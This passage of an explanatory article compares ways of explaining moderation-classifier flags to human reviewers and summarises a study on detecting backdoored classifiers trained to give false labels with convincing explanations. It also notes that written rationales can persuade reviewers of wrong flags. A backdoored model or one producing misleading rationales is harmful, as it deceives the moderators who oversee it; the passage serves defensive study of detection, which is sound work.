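The table compares highlights and written rationales with the simplest way of querying the classifier directly, which is to remove a word and check the new score.

| | Faithfulness | Relevance to the policy | Risk of persuading a reviewer of a wrong flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight from an attribution | Varies with the method, baseline and sampling | Low, because it names no rule | Moderate, because it can hide harmless context |
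| Written rationale | Unknown unless someone tests it | High if correct, because it can name the rule and the context | High, because a model can argue for either verdict |
| Word-removal check | High for the edit that was tested | Low, because it names no rule | Probably low, though nobody has measured it |

The last column is the least certain, because no experiment has compared all three with the same reviewers and posts. Carton and colleagues found that adding highlights to a verdict barely changed people's agreement with the classifier. GPT-3's reasons clearly changed people's ratings, but those participants saw no separate verdict, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

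Someone debugging a classifier mainly needs to know what it responded to, and a removal check shows this for a particular edit. A moderator deciding whether a post breaks a rule gets more from a sentence that connects the post to the rule, as the tags at Snapchat did. That sentence can be useful even if it has nothing to do with the classifier, as long as the moderator treats it as a second opinion and checks it.

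### Testing the words that a rationale quotes

An operator could combine the two by having the guard quote the words behind its reason, then removing those words and running the guard again. Suppose the guard flags the Python prompt, quoting "kill" and "Python" and writing that the user wants to kill a python, which would break a rule on animal cruelty. With the invented scores from earlier, deleting "kill" lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.05, but deleting "Python" raises it to 0.65. The reviewer can discard this reason because the animal played no part in the flag.

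Suppose the guard instead writes that the prompt breaks the violence rule by asking how to kill, and quotes only "kill". This reason passes the test because removing the word removes the flag, but the flag is still wrong. The test can expose a reason that doesn't match the guard's behaviour, but it can't show that the guard applied the rule correctly.

The closest published test is in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (Liu and Zou, 2026). A backdoor is a hidden trigger, planted during training, that makes a classifier give a label chosen by an attacker. Liu and Zou ask the classifier for a label and up to two exact quotations from the text. They then run it on the quotations alone and on the text without them. The quotations look suspicious if they don't produce the same label on their own, or if the label stays the same without them. The method also checks whether separate parts of the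 text get the same label as the whole.

This procedure improved detection on news articles when attackers had trained the classifier to give convincing explanations as well as false labels, but it did not stop all the attacks. A simpler check, which compares the words of the classifier's summary with those of the text, beat every competing detector on five datasets, including one of toxic comments, but the attackers in those tests had not tried to disguise the explanations.

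Liu and Zou were looking for tampered classifiers and did not involve human reviewers, so it is still unknown whether tested quotations help a moderator reject a false flag. An untampered classifier could also fail the test, as the either-word classifier for drug sales would if it quoted only "pills". Liu and Zou partly allow for this by comparing each result with those for normal texts.

The test needs only a few extra runs per flag. A greater concern is that reviewers might read a "verified" mark beside a rationale as confirmation of the flag. It would be safer to show the result itself, such as "Without 'kill', the score falls from 0.60 to 0.05", and let the reviewer decide whether the text breaks the rule.
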